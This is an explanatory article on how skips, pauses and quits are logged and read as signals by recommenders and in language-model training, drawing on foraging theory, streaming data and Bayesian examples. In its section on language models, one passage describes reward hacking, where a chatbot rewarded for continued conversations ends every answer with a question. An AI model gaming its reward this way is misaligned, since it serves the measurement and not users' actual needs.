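# Skipping, pausing and quitting as evidence of what users value

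## What skip and abandonment signals are, and what it means to value something

Skip and abandonment signals are records of people stopping or moving on, such as when they skip a song, swipe past a video, close an app or leave a chatbot's answer without a reply. The company that runs the service logs each act and its time. Companies use these logs to train recommender systems, the software that chooses which songs, videos or posts each user sees, and more recently to train language models. Engineers usually count the act against whatever the person left. An implicit negative signal is an act that others interpret as a sign of dissatisfaction, although the person did not do it to give feedback.

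On an ordinary evening, a woman puts on a playlist while she cooks and skips a song after four seconds. After dinner she starts a film and pauses it after 38 minutes. She picks up her phone, swipes through short videos for a while and closes the app. Before bed she asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool rug, reads the answer and never writes back.

Four services now hold a line of data about her, and an engineer would struggle to conclude anything from any of them. She may dislike the song, or she may have heard it twice at work that day. The film may have bored her, or the phone may have rung. She may have closed the video app in disgust or because it was eleven o'clock. The chatbot's data is the hardest to interpret because the two most likely explanations are opposites. Either the rug is clean or the advice was so useless that she went to look elsewhere, and the log would look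 the same in both cases.

### Sorting the signals

The acts differ in what the person leaves and for how long.

| Signal | What the person leaves | For how long | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | One item, for the next in the same service | Perhaps only tonight | She heard the song this morning |
| Pause | Nothing yet | Seconds, or for good | The phone rang |
| Abandoned task | A search, purchase or conversation, with no visible sign of success | Until the need comes back | The answer was already on the screen |
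| Ended session | The whole service | Usually hours | Bedtime |
| Failure to return | The whole service | Open-ended | She no longer needs it |
| Interruption or rephrasing in a chat | One answer, while the conversation goes on | Moments | She thought of a better way to ask |

The acts in the table become more serious and harder to attribute to a particular cause as you go down from the skip to the failure to return. A skip takes one tap and applies to one song. Deleting an app is more serious, but if the user watched three hundred videos that week, nobody can tell which of them made her leave. For pauses and failures to return, the analyst must also decide how long to wait before counting them as departures. Rephrasing is unusual because the user says what was wrong, as in "No, I meant wool", which makes it close to deliberate feedback.

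### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is what people give deliberately to express a preference, such as a star rating, a thumbs-down or a tap on "not interested". Implicit feedback is what engineers infer from ordinary use. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, which is that ratings are clear but scarce, since most people do not bother to give them, while behavioural data is plentiful but noisy. For example, someone may click by accident or buy a gift.

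In *GISTBench*, Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) at Meta classify signals as positive or negative and as explicit or implicit. In the short-video data they released for testing language models, likes, comments, shares and follows are explicit and positive, long watching is implicit and positive, and a quick swipe to the next video is implicit and negative. Long watches are the most common, followed by swipes and then explicit signals. The researchers warn that a swipe may reflect passing disinterest, fatigue with a kind of content or a poor match with what the viewer is doing. Someone who skips several cooking videos, for example, may still love cooking.

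The labels are partly a matter of convention. For KuaiRec, a public dataset of video viewing, Fostiropoulos and colleagues count watching between 30% and 90% of a video as implicit approval and anything above 90% as explicit approval, though the viewer pressed nothing in either case. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Positive Signals*, count low watch-completion as an implicit negative. A viewer who leaves a third of the way through could therefore be labelled mildly approving or dissatisfied, depending on the threshold the researcher chooses.

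Companies want these signals anyway, mainly because there are so many of them. Positive acts make up 7.4% of the behaviour in KuaiRec, by Cheng and colleagues' count, and 6.3% in an advertising dataset, so a company that learned only from those would discard most of its records. Implicit signals also require no effort from the user, and they cover people who never press a button. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that controls such as "see less like this" are often little used, but that when people do use them, the results agree well with surveys and measures of quality.

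There is also good evidence that skips help predict what a person will do next. Cheng and colleagues took models that forecast clicks from a user's recent history and replaced part of the positive history with recent skips and half-watched items, keeping the total length the same. They measured the effect with AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks the items people clicked above the ones they did not. AUC rose by 1.9% to 9.6% across five model designs and three public datasets. But better click forecasts don't show whether skips also carry information about what a person values.

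### Momentary and reflective preference

A momentary preference is what a person is inclined to do at the moment of choice, while a reflective preference is what she would endorse after considering her goals and the consequences. When the two coincide, as they often do, the meaning of a skip is clear.

Inferring what people value from what they do usually relies on the revealed-preference assumption that people's choices show what they prefer. The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. In its simplest form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person treats X as at least as good as Y if she chose X from a set of options that also contained Y. Applying this definition requires knowing the set of options, which skip logs rarely include. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds that the system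 supplies many of those options and may change users' tastes in the process, which makes it hard to tell whether it has learned their preferences or shaped them.

Online platforms apply the assumption to engagement, meaning measured use of a service, such as session length, replies or return visits. Longer sessions then count as happier users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this goes wrong even at a company that wants nothing except its users' happiness. Their example is a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips at a party. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl. She may be hoping that he will take it away. With a bowl of salad the refill would probably have been welcome, and the eating alone does not tell the host which case he is in. (Their formal model gives the user an impulsive self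 and a forward-looking one.)

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from "normative" ones, which represent a person's actual interests. It names five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, little personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. Its evidence on passive choice comes from four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after joining, between 25% and 43% of employees belonged to the plan when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. The employees' views about retirement are unlikely to have changed that much. A feed that plays the next video automatically similarly makes staying the default,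 while leaving requires an action. This is a reason to treat another minute of watching as weak evidence of what a user values.

Leaving can still be the mistake, and the same economists have a small calculation that shows how. Suppose a person gives full weight to whatever happens now and half weight to everything later. She faces something that costs her 4 units of effort and repays 6 a little afterwards. Put a film with a slow opening in that role. Seen from several days ahead, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, and the film is worth watching:

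−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1

On the night itself the effort is immediate and the reward is not:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

A viewer plans on Monday to watch a film on Friday. She learns nothing new about the film in the meantime, but on Friday she turns it off partway through. Her plan and her decision to quit are both choices, and they contradict each other. The revealed-preference assumption gives no way to decide between them.

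A skip, pause or quit can't show by itself what a person values. A serviceable test is whether the person would endorse the act later, when informed and unhurried. The philosopher Richard Arneson set a stricter standard, "ideally considered preferences", which he defined as those a person would have after thorough deliberation with all the pertinent information, "in a calm mood, while thinking clearly and making no reasoning errors". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there seems to be no easy way to work out what those preferences would be. With a skipped song, for example, the listener would have to hear it through to be informed about it, and the skip prevented that.

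The test also applies only to the act, not to the item. The woman in the kitchen might say the next morning that she was right to skip, because there are plenty of songs and she skips anything that doesn't grab her. She is endorsing her habit and has no opinion of the song, so an engineer who lowers the song's score because of her endorsement is making an extra inference.

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) asks researchers to distinguish between behaviour, preference and value. She argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and easier to predict, so a system that learns from behaviour will learn mostly from them. Her paper offers a framework and no experiment, but a study described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) provides some support. Ziv Epstein and colleagues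 surveyed 715 users of the social network X about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. People reply to what angers them, and the ranking counts the reply as interest. This finding concerns actions that count as positive, so separate evidence is needed on whether skips mislead in a comparable way.

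### How the acts enter a recommender

A typical recommender gathers candidate items, predicts how the user would react to each one, combines the predictions into a score and sorts the items by it. Cunningham and colleagues describe the core of the score as a weighted sum, in which the predicted probability of each user action is multiplied by a weight the company has chosen for that action.

X has published its own version. PPC Land (2026) reported that the code X released in January 2026 uses a model to predict 15 reactions to every post, including likes, replies, viewing time, "not interested", blocks and reports, and gives the hostile ones negative weights. X published the values of the weights in August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability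 that a particular viewer will react that way, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

None of the 15 reactions is a skip. A quick scroll past a post enters the sum as viewing time that never happened. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's reading of the August code with the help of AI, puts the weight of viewing time at 0.004 per second. Suppose, with invented probabilities and most of the terms left out, that the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.25% chance of tapping "not interested", and expects her to look at it for 12 seconds:

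0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 12 − 43.2 × 0.0025 = 0.040

If the model predicts that she will scroll on after one second, the total drops to −0.004. That prediction alone, without any complaint, ranks the post below every post whose total is zero or higher.

The weights also change over time. By December 2026, Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which follows each release of the code, put "not interested" at −55.72 and a like at 0.708.

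### How they enter a language model

A recommender picks from items that already exist. A language model writes its answer, so training on people's reactions changes what there is to react to. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters read a prompt with two candidate answers, A and B, and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r, so that the scores account for the raters' choices. The standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

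P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the scores are equal, A wins half the time, and when A leads by one point, it wins about 73% of the time. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the language model close to where it started.

Instead of relying on raters, developers can train a reward model to predict something a user does, such as continuing the conversation. This is called a user-signal model. Collecting this data is far cheaper than paying raters, and it comes from people with real needs instead of from test prompts. But unlike raters, who are asked to judge two answers, users see only one and may leave for an unrelated reason, such as dinner being ready. When an action doesn't reflect the user's satisfaction, training can also make the mismatch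 worse. For example, a model rewarded for continued conversations can earn more reward by ending every answer with a question. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

### Three readings of a skip

These systems all have to assign a number to the song the woman skipped after four seconds, and the right number depends on why she skipped it. The skip may have been a considered judgement, if she knows the song, or her own taste, well enough that she would stand by the choice tomorrow. It may have been an impulse that she would regret if she heard the chorus. Or it may have been a comparison, in which she thought the song was fine but expected to like something else, one tap away, more.

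A single skip can be part considered judgement, part impulse and part comparison, but these readings lead to different predictions. If skips are mostly considered judgements, people should skip the same songs again next week, and a short delay before they can skip should make little difference. If skips are mostly impulses, the delay should prevent many of them. If they are mostly comparisons, the number of skips should rise and fall with what people expect to come next, even when the song is the same.

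## Why a skip measures a comparison and not the worth of the item

A person leaves a song or a film when going looks better than staying. What she gains by going depends on her outside option, the best thing she could do instead, and on the cost of switching to it. She leaves when

V < O − c

where V is the value she expects from continuing, O is the value she expects from the outside option and c is the cost of switching. The song itself affects only V.

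With invented numbers, suppose the rest of the song is worth 5 to the woman in the kitchen and she expects 6 from the next one. If her hands are wet and the phone is across the room, the effort of switching subtracts 2, so skipping is worth 4 and she lets the song play. If the phone is beside the chopping board, the effort subtracts only 0.5, so skipping is worth 5.5 and she skips, even though she likes the song just as much as in the first case.

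Her decision can change even when the song doesn't. A friend may have sent her a new album, which raises O. Guests may be two minutes away, so she won't reach the part of a long song that she likes, and V falls. If they are only ten seconds away, no other song is worth the trouble either, and she may let this one play. Or her mood may change, since a song that suited chopping onions is too loud for company. The rule can also keep a poor song playing. If a song is worth 3, the next one is worth 4 and the trouble of switching subtracts 2, she stays, and the log records a complete play of a song she doesn't much like.

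Even V is only her estimate of the song's worth, because four seconds in she has heard only the opening. Researchers who study how people look for information call this kind of estimate information scent, which *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm* (2018) describes as a person's estimate of how much time and effort further information will take and how much it will be worth. A good song with a dull introduction has poor information scent. The same paper notes that people prefer extra physical effort to extra mental effort, so c depends on mental effort as well as time. Choosing another film from a menu takes thought, unlike swiping to the next video.

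### The marginal value theorem

In a feed, the outside option is mostly more of the same feed. Its value depends on how long she will stay with each of the next items, so O is hard to fix in advance. The ecologist Eric Charnov solved this problem for animals in 1976. A bird feeding on a bush finds berries quickly at first and then more slowly, and it eats nothing while flying to another bush. According to Charnov's marginal value theorem, the best moment to leave is when the bird's rate of intake falls to the "average capture rate for the habitat" (Charnov, quoted in Dunning 1988, *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*).

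The derivation is short. Let g(t) be the total gain after t seconds on one item, and let τ be the time it takes to switch. If all items are alike, the long-run gain per second is

R = g(t) / (t + τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best t:

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

The left side is the gain per second from staying a moment longer. The right side is the average gain per second over the whole outing, including time spent switching. Once the left side drops below the right, the user gives up more than they gain with each further second on the item.

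Take g(t) = A√t, a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, where A stands for how good the items are. The condition becomes

A / (2√t) = A√t / (t + τ)

A cancels, and what remains is t = τ. The best stay is exactly as long as the switch.

| Switching time | Best stay | Gain per item | Gain per second | Items per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 2A | 0.25A | 7.5 |
| 1 second | 1 second | A | 0.5A | 30 |

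Suppose a company redesigns its app so that switching takes one second instead of four. Its users now stay a quarter as long on each item, move on four times as often, and gain twice as much per second. An engineer who reads short stays as dissatisfaction would conclude that the catalogue had got much worse. Doubling A, however, would make every item twice as good without changing the viewing times.

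That last result holds only when all items are alike. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, proved it for any gain curve that someone stretches vertically, and showed that it breaks down as soon as items differ. People should then stay longer on the better ones. With the square-root curve the best stays have a simple form. Every item should hold her until its own rate of gain, A_i/(2√t_i), has fallen to the average R that all items share, and solving for R gives

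t_i = τ × A_i² / (average of A²)

Suppose half the items have A = 1 and half have A = 2, so that the average of A² is 2.5. If switching takes four seconds, the best time to stay is 1.6 seconds on a weaker item and 6.4 seconds on a better one. If switching takes one second, the best times are 0.4 and 1.6 seconds. A stay of 1.6 seconds is therefore best for a weaker item in an app where switching takes four seconds, and for a better item in an app where it takes one.

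The formula also shows that the best stay on an item can change when the item itself does not. If every item has A = 1 and switching takes four seconds, the best stay on each is four seconds. If half of them then improve to A = 2, the best stay on each of the others drops to 1.6 seconds. Calcagno and colleagues proved the general result that improving any one kind of item shortens the best stay on all the others. So when items differ, the time someone spends on one is evidence of its quality only relative to what else was on offer.

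### From berries to documents

*Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) applied the theorem to people looking for information with Scatter/Gather, a program that sorted a large collection of documents into clusters. A user opened a cluster, scanned the titles and saved the relevant ones. The program listed titles in no useful order, so relevant ones turned up at a steady rate. Pirolli and Card calculated that if the program put the titles most likely to be relevant first, users would find relevant documents faster and leave each cluster sooner, so in that setting a shorter visit is a sign of a better product.

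Pirolli and Card also borrowed a model of how foragers choose their diet, which applies to items that people skip at once. The forager ranks items by their yield per minute and accepts a lower-ranked item only if it yields at least as much per minute as the better ones do on average. Their example is junk mail, which a busy person throws away because there are better things to read, however much or little of it arrives. *The Rising Entropy of English in the Attention Economy* (2021) applies the rule to media, where an item gets no time if its rate of return never reaches that of its surroundings. A viewer will therefore skip a video that yields 3 units a minute in a feed that averages 5, but might enjoy the same video on a plane with only four to choose from.

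By the time Pirolli and Card published *Information foraging* (1999), this had become a general theory with models of patches, scent and diet. It assumes that people, where they can, change their habits or surroundings to gain valuable information as fast as possible. That value depends on the task. Pirolli and Card wrote in their earlier paper that neither the value nor the relevance of a source is intrinsic to it, and that both often change while the person is working. A page about wool rugs is worth a great deal to someone who has just spilled wine on hers, and nothing to her an hour later.

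### How far people depart from the optimum

The theorem describes an optimal chooser, so this argument seems to assume that people choose well, and doubt about that was the reason for studying skips. *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens, 1988) lists among the patch model's assumptions that the forager is completely informed and recognises each type of patch on arrival. Nobody swiping through videos has that much information. Pirolli and Card answered that an optimality model describes an adaptation that would be beneficial if nothing blocked it, and that using one does not imply that people have perfect information or unlimited computing power. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how far people are from the optimum, which several experiments have measured.

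Le Heron, Kolling and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging*, had 39 people play a computer game in which they collected milk from a series of fields for money. The flow of milk in each field dwindled, and walking to the next one took six seconds. On a rich farm half the fields were high-yielding, and on a poor farm half were low-yielding. People stayed 3.6 seconds longer in the same kind of field when it was on the poor farm. They also stayed too long everywhere, about 18 seconds on average where the theorem gives about 10. A rough calculation from the game's settings puts the loss at only about 8% of the milk, so they had little reason to correct this. But they adjusted almost optimally between the farms. The flow of milk at which they left a field differed by 3.33 units, close to the optimal 3.30.

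In a second experiment, the same researchers gave 29 older adults a placebo on one day and cabergoline, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors, on another. On the drug, people left the fields of the poor farm earlier. The fields and the alternatives were the same on both days, so this is strong evidence that a change inside the person can produce an earlier exit.

People also leave sooner when switching takes less time. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed the milk data together with data from a berry-picking game played by 29 people and an experiment on eight rats. In the berry game, the farms differed only in whether the walk between patches took 2.8 or 5 seconds, and people stayed longer in a patch when the walk was longer. Both species overstayed in all three datasets, and an individual's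 leaving times in identical conditions typically varied by 20% to 50% of their average. A substantial minority of individuals barely responded to the difference between rich and poor surroundings, so most people tend to compare a patch with the alternatives, but not everyone does.

The closest thing to a feed with changing contents is a video game in which 34 people steered an astronaut around four areas, opening boxes of coins. Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, made all four areas rich in some rounds and only two rich in others. The first box in a rich area always held 8 coins, and each box after that held one fewer. People were more likely to leave a rich area when the other three were also rich. They also left sooner in 25-second rounds than in 50-second rounds, because the shorter rounds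 gave them time only for the fullest boxes.

These players left rich areas earlier than was optimal and poor ones later, so the lengths of their stays varied too little. In other studies, the usual error is staying too long. In *Research on re-searching*, people picking berries on a screen left close to the point the theorem gives, with some overstaying. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* found overstaying only in the humans, even though the experimenters had told them beforehand that trying to find every reward would hurt their results.

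The theorem therefore predicts poorly how many seconds a person will stay, but fairly well whether she will stay longer or leave sooner when the surroundings change. The argument against reading a skip as a rating of the item depends only on the second prediction. If she chooses less than optimally, the argument is stronger, because her biases and erratic timing are further causes of leaving that have nothing to do with the item.

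The objection is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a formula like the one for t_i to infer how much people valued each video from how long they watched. If viewers behave like the astronauts, who treated good and bad areas too much alike, the calculation will understate the differences. The experimenters also knew that everyone in these games wanted more milk or more coins. With a feed, we don't know what people are trying to get, and better timing data won't solve that problem. A person can quickly find the option that seems best at the moment and still regret how they spent the evening.

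If people also overstay in apps, leaving an item would be stronger evidence against it than staying is for it, because someone who tends to linger has usually passed the point where leaving was better by the time she leaves. But the walks in these games took several seconds and a swipe takes a fraction of one, and people may not overstay when moving on is that quick.

### What one skip is worth as evidence

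If people skip songs they like whenever something better is a tap away, a skip can still be evidence of dislike, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. The figures here are invented (real skip rates differ between services). Suppose the woman dislikes 20% of the songs a service plays her. She skips 80% of the songs she dislikes and 35% of those she likes. Then

P(dislike | skip) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.35) = 0.16 / 0.44 ≈ 36%

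A listener skips 44 out of 100 songs, but she likes 28 of the 44. A skip raises the probability that she dislikes a song from 20% to 36%, which is useful, but an engineer who labels each skipped song "disliked" will be wrong more often than right.

The 35% of liked songs that she skips depends as much on her alternatives and how easily she can switch to them as on her taste, and the company can change it. Suppose a redesign makes skipping easier, so that she now skips 90% of the songs she dislikes and 60% of those she likes. She skips 66 songs in 100 instead of 44, and the probability that she dislikes a skipped song falls to 27%. The company has 50% more skips to learn from, but each is weaker evidence that she dislikes the song.

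Repeated skips should be stronger evidence of dislike than one skip. Each skip multiplies the odds of dislike by 0.80/0.35, or about 2.3. The odds start at 1 to 4, and three skips raise them to about 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. This holds only if the skips are independent, meaning that once we know whether she likes the song, one skip makes another neither more nor less likely. Three skips of the same song in three different weeks, for unrelated reasons, may be close to independent.

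Skips in one sitting don't, because they share a mood, a deadline and a hand that is already on the phone. Suppose the app plays her three songs by the same band in one evening, and the engineer wants to know whether she dislikes the band. Keep the same averages, but let them come from two kinds of evening. One evening in five she is restless and skips everything. On the other four she skips 75% of what she dislikes and about 19% of what she likes. The chance of three skips in a row is then

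disliked band: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.54

liked band: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1875³ ≈ 0.21

Three skips now bring the probability of dislike to only about 40%, barely above the 36% after one skip. If three in ten evenings are restless and the averages stay the same, the probability after three skips is 32%, lower than after one, because a long run of skips is mostly evidence that the evening is restless.

The rest of the session can help distinguish dislike of the song from a mood to skip everything. If she played even one other song through that night, she wasn't in such a mood, and a single skip then raises the probability of dislike to 50%. One skip among songs she let play is better evidence of dislike than three skips in a row.

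The foraging games suggest that the dependence can outlast a sitting. The players whom Simonelli and colleagues started on short rounds went on to visit more areas in the long rounds that followed than players who had the long rounds first, possibly because they had got used to leaving early. Scholey and colleagues found something more permanent. They modelled the chance of leaving at each moment as

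P(leave) = 1 / (1 + e^(k + B × current reward))

where B is the weight a person gives to the reward in front of her and k is a lean towards staying or leaving whatever the reward. The version that fitted best kept k fixed for each person across rich and poor surroundings, and for almost everyone it leaned towards leaving. (They overstayed all the same, because they gave the current reward so much weight.)

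Averaging over many skips removes random variation in timing but not a consistent bias. If listeners have such a bias too, a service could collect a hundred skips from one listener and still mistake her habit for her taste. It would do better to judge each skip against her usual skip rate, and to give more weight to skips from people who rarely skip.

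## What recorded skips of songs and videos show

### How often people skip

Spotify listeners abandoned almost half of the songs they started, according to *The Skip*, a 2014 post on the blog Music Machinery. Paul Lamere analysed several billion plays and found that listeners had left 24.1% of songs within five seconds, 35.1% within thirty seconds and 48.6% before the end. The average listener skipped about once every four minutes. Lamere counted every song that stopped early, so his figures include songs that ended because someone closed the app.

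The skip rate depended heavily on who was listening and what they were doing. Listeners skipped 51.1% of songs on mobile devices and 40.1% on desktop computers. Young teenagers skipped well over half of their songs, and people in their thirties about 35%. Listeners skipped least while they were asleep or at work, and more at weekends. Lamere concluded that people skip when they have attention to spare. If so, a song may play to the end because the listener likes it or because she isn't paying attention.

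Listeners skipped about 55% of songs on radio stations built around an artist and about 46% of songs on albums they had picked themselves, a smaller difference than one might expect. Few people put on an album if they dislike nearly half of it, so many of the album skips probably had other causes. Replying to a reader, Lamere wrote that for many people skipping is just the easiest way to browse for new music, and not necessarily a "down vote".

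It is hard to say whether people skip more than they used to. *An Analysis of the Evolution of Music Listening Data* (Shashaani, Seshadri and Knees, 2025) compared skip rates in three public datasets. In Spotify data from 2018, people skipped about 66% of songs. In data from Last.fm, a service that records what its members play, the yearly rate never exceeded 6.1% between 2005 and 2020, or 1.5% in a smaller Last.fm dataset. The Spotify data include a label for how much of each song people played. The Last.fm data give only the times of plays, so the researchers assumed a skip whenever the next song followed within 30 seconds.

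That cut-off can't explain the whole gap, because the listeners in the Music Machinery analysis had skipped 35% of songs by then. Shashaani and her co-authors suspect that the trends partly reflect how people assembled each dataset. In the larger Last.fm dataset, the skip rate rose after 2012 while the amount of listening fell, but the two showed no clear relation over the whole period.

### Where in a song people leave

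Donier (2020), in *The universality of skipping behaviours on music streaming platforms*, examined the exact moments at which Spotify's listeners skip. If N(t) people are still listening after t seconds and s(t) of them leave per second, the share of the remaining audience that leaves is

λ(t) = s(t) / N(t)

Plotted over the length of a song, this gives the song's skip profile, corrected for the shrinking audience. Donier modelled it as a sum of three parts:

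λ(t) = λ₀ / (τ₀ + t)^α + responses to musical events + a rise before the end

The opening term describes people deciding whether they want the song at all. Across 100 popular songs, α was about 1.25 and τ₀ was about half a second. With those values, a listener who is still there after ten seconds is about one-sixth as likely to leave in the next moment as she was after two. After that, people leave slowly, except in bursts after musical transitions, such as the start of a chorus or the entry of a new instrument. The fitted response to a transition peaks about five seconds after it and takes another fifteen seconds to fall by half. Near the end, people leave faster again as they look forward to the next song.

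Earlier research found that each song has a distinctive skip profile that barely changes between dates or regions. Donier added that the response to a transition has the same shape across genres, for free and paying users, and whether or not Spotify had recommended the song.

The song itself largely determines when people leave it. The implications for individual taste are less clear, because the same stable average could arise if the same few people leave at every chorus or if everyone has a small chance of leaving at any chorus. The difference affects how strongly a skip indicates dislike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the people who like a song and 3% of those who dislike it leave during a quiet stretch. A skip there triples the odds of dislike. If a chorus makes a further 4% of both groups leave, the rates become 5% and 7%, and a skip multiplies the odds by only 1.4. But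 if the chorus doubles both rates instead, a skip still triples the odds. An engineer can't distinguish these cases from the skip profile alone and would need the histories of individual listeners.

Lamere noticed something similar when he compared whole songs. In the comments under the Music Machinery post, he wrote that songs with a very strong hook, such as Flo Rida's "Whistle", also have a very high skip rate. He thought such songs demand attention, which bothers people who are trying to work. Ambient music has a low skip rate. A recommender trained only to avoid skips could therefore come to favour music that listeners barely notice.

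### Skipping sessions and skipping songs people like

Meggetto (2024), in *The Users' Behaviour in Audio Streaming Services*, studied whole listening sessions instead of single songs. He took about 125 million Spotify sessions from the summer of 2018, each 10 to 20 songs long, and scored every song from 1 (barely played) to 5 (played in full). He then used a clustering algorithm to group sessions with similar sequences of scores, and settled on four types. "Listeners" play nearly everything, "skippers" play almost nothing through, and the other two types switch partway from listening to skipping or from skipping to listening.

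On weekdays, skippers made up 41.1% of the 20-song sessions and 25.1% of the 10-song sessions. Meggetto suggests that people often use long sessions as background, with large playlists that suit them less well. But some of the difference must come from measuring sessions in songs, because a person who keeps skipping gets through twenty songs much sooner.

The data don't identify users, so a "skipper" session could reflect the person listening or the occasion. There is some support for the occasion, since skipper sessions were most common in the evening and least common in the morning. They also made up a high share of sessions in which people played their own collections, about as high as for radio and charts and higher than for personalised playlists. People presumably save songs because they like them, so many of the skips in their own collections must be of songs they like.

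Listeners have several ordinary reasons to do that. One, which Meggetto mentions, is having heard the song recently somewhere else. Readers of the Music Machinery post added that someone may step through a playlist on a phone to reach one song, or leave a song once its chorus starts repeating. A radio programmer wrote that even the biggest hits wear out, generally after 1,000 to 2,000 plays, and that stations then stop playing them for a year.

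### How a skip enters a recommender

Engineers can include a skip in the history that a model uses to make a prediction, or they can use it during training as an example of a wrong answer.

Cheng and colleagues used skips as history. In their main tests on two video datasets, the software took a user's 50 most recent positive acts and 50 most recent negative ones and merged them in order of time. A recommender represents each item as a vector, a list of numbers learned from data. To each item's vector the software added one for the kind of act and another for its place in the sequence:

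entry = item + (positive or negative) + position

The model then compared these entries with a candidate video and predicted whether the user would respond positively. In a refined version, the effect of a skip also depended on the candidate, so a skipped cooking video could count against another cooking video but hardly against a football video. On KuaiRec, the simple version raised the AUC of one standard model from 0.836 to 0.865 and the refined version raised it to 0.871, so most of the gain came from including the negative acts at all.

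The same researchers checked whether the skips themselves were responsible. When they replaced the skipped items with random ones, predictions on the two datasets with millions of items became worse than with positive acts alone. Shuffling the positive and negative labels made predictions even worse. Using skips from any time in a user's history, instead of the latest ones, also reduced accuracy. If skips were mostly settled judgements, old ones should be nearly as useful as new ones, so this result suggests that skips reflect passing interests. But recent skips are also more likely to concern the kind of thing the service is showing now, which could explain the same result.

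Mei, Bembom and Ehmann, in *Hard Negative Sampling for Music Recommendation* (2024), used skips as wrong answers when training a model at Pandora, an internet radio service. The model learned to predict which song a listener would give a thumbs-up. Such training pairs each right answer with a wrong one, often a random song from the catalogue. Random songs are too easy to reject, so a model tested against them scores above 99%. The researchers therefore replaced some of them with songs the listener had skipped or given a thumbs-down. Skips outnumbered thumbs-downs by 13 to 1 in their data.

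The mathematics shows why this helps. A common training loss for a right answer with score s⁺ and a wrong answer with score s⁻ is

loss = −log σ(s⁺) − log(1 − σ(s⁻)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Training pushes the wrong answer's score, s⁻, down with a force of σ(s⁻). Suppose the model gives a random polka a score of −4 for a listener who loves pop. The push is then 0.02, and the model learns almost nothing. If a pop song that she skipped has a score of 1, the push is 0.73, about forty times as strong. The push is the same whether she skipped the song because she can't stand it or because she had already heard it that morning.

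Mei and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving once about 30% of the wrong answers used in training were real ones. They chose a model with 40%, which also needed 30% fewer passes through the training data. They tested it for one week on eight million listeners against an older type of model that used no individual negative feedback. The rate of thumbs-ups was 2.4% higher, the number of completed plays was 0.8% higher, and the recommendations were slightly more varied. The test can't separate the effect of how the systems treated skips from the effects of other differences between them.

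Training on skips can also make a recommender worse. Shashaani and colleagues added skips to the training of SASRec, a standard model for predicting the next item, on which the Pandora model was also based. With Last.fm data from 2014, SASRec ranked the correct next song first in 32.0% of cases, up from 30.3% without skips. With data from 2015, that share fell from 26.8% to 10.1%, although people had skipped about as often in both years. Two simpler models improved in every year but remained far less accurate than SASRec in most years. The researchers got better results when they sampled the data to include more skips.

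### How the length of an item distorts completion

Many systems have no skip button, so they rely on the share of an item that a person played. This share depends on the item's length as well as its appeal. Suppose someone watches 12 seconds of each of three videos. The labels below use the cut-offs that Fostiropoulos and colleagues applied to KuaiRec.

| Length of video | Share watched | Label |
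|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 120%, because it loops | Explicit approval |
| 20 seconds | 60% | Implicit approval |
| 60 seconds | 20% | No approval |

She watched each video for the same amount of time, so the labels differ only because the videos differ in length. Counting seconds watched instead of the share of each video watched reverses the bias, since someone can watch a ten-minute video for far more seconds than a clip.

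Cheng and colleagues used a much higher threshold on the same dataset, counting a view as positive only if the person watched for at least twice the video's length. Watching a video once from start to finish therefore counted as negative, as did swiping it away. So the gains on KuaiRec come partly from knowing what people watched only once, and not only from knowing what they skipped.

Length also distorts completion rates for songs. In the Music Machinery data, about 79% of the people who were still listening after 30 seconds reached the end. If songs last three and a half minutes on average and people leave at a steady rate after the first half-minute, about 58% of listeners would finish a two-minute song and about 39% would finish a seven-minute one, even if they liked both equally. An engineer can remove much of this distortion by comparing each play with other people's plays of items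 of similar length.

### How many skips make a dislike

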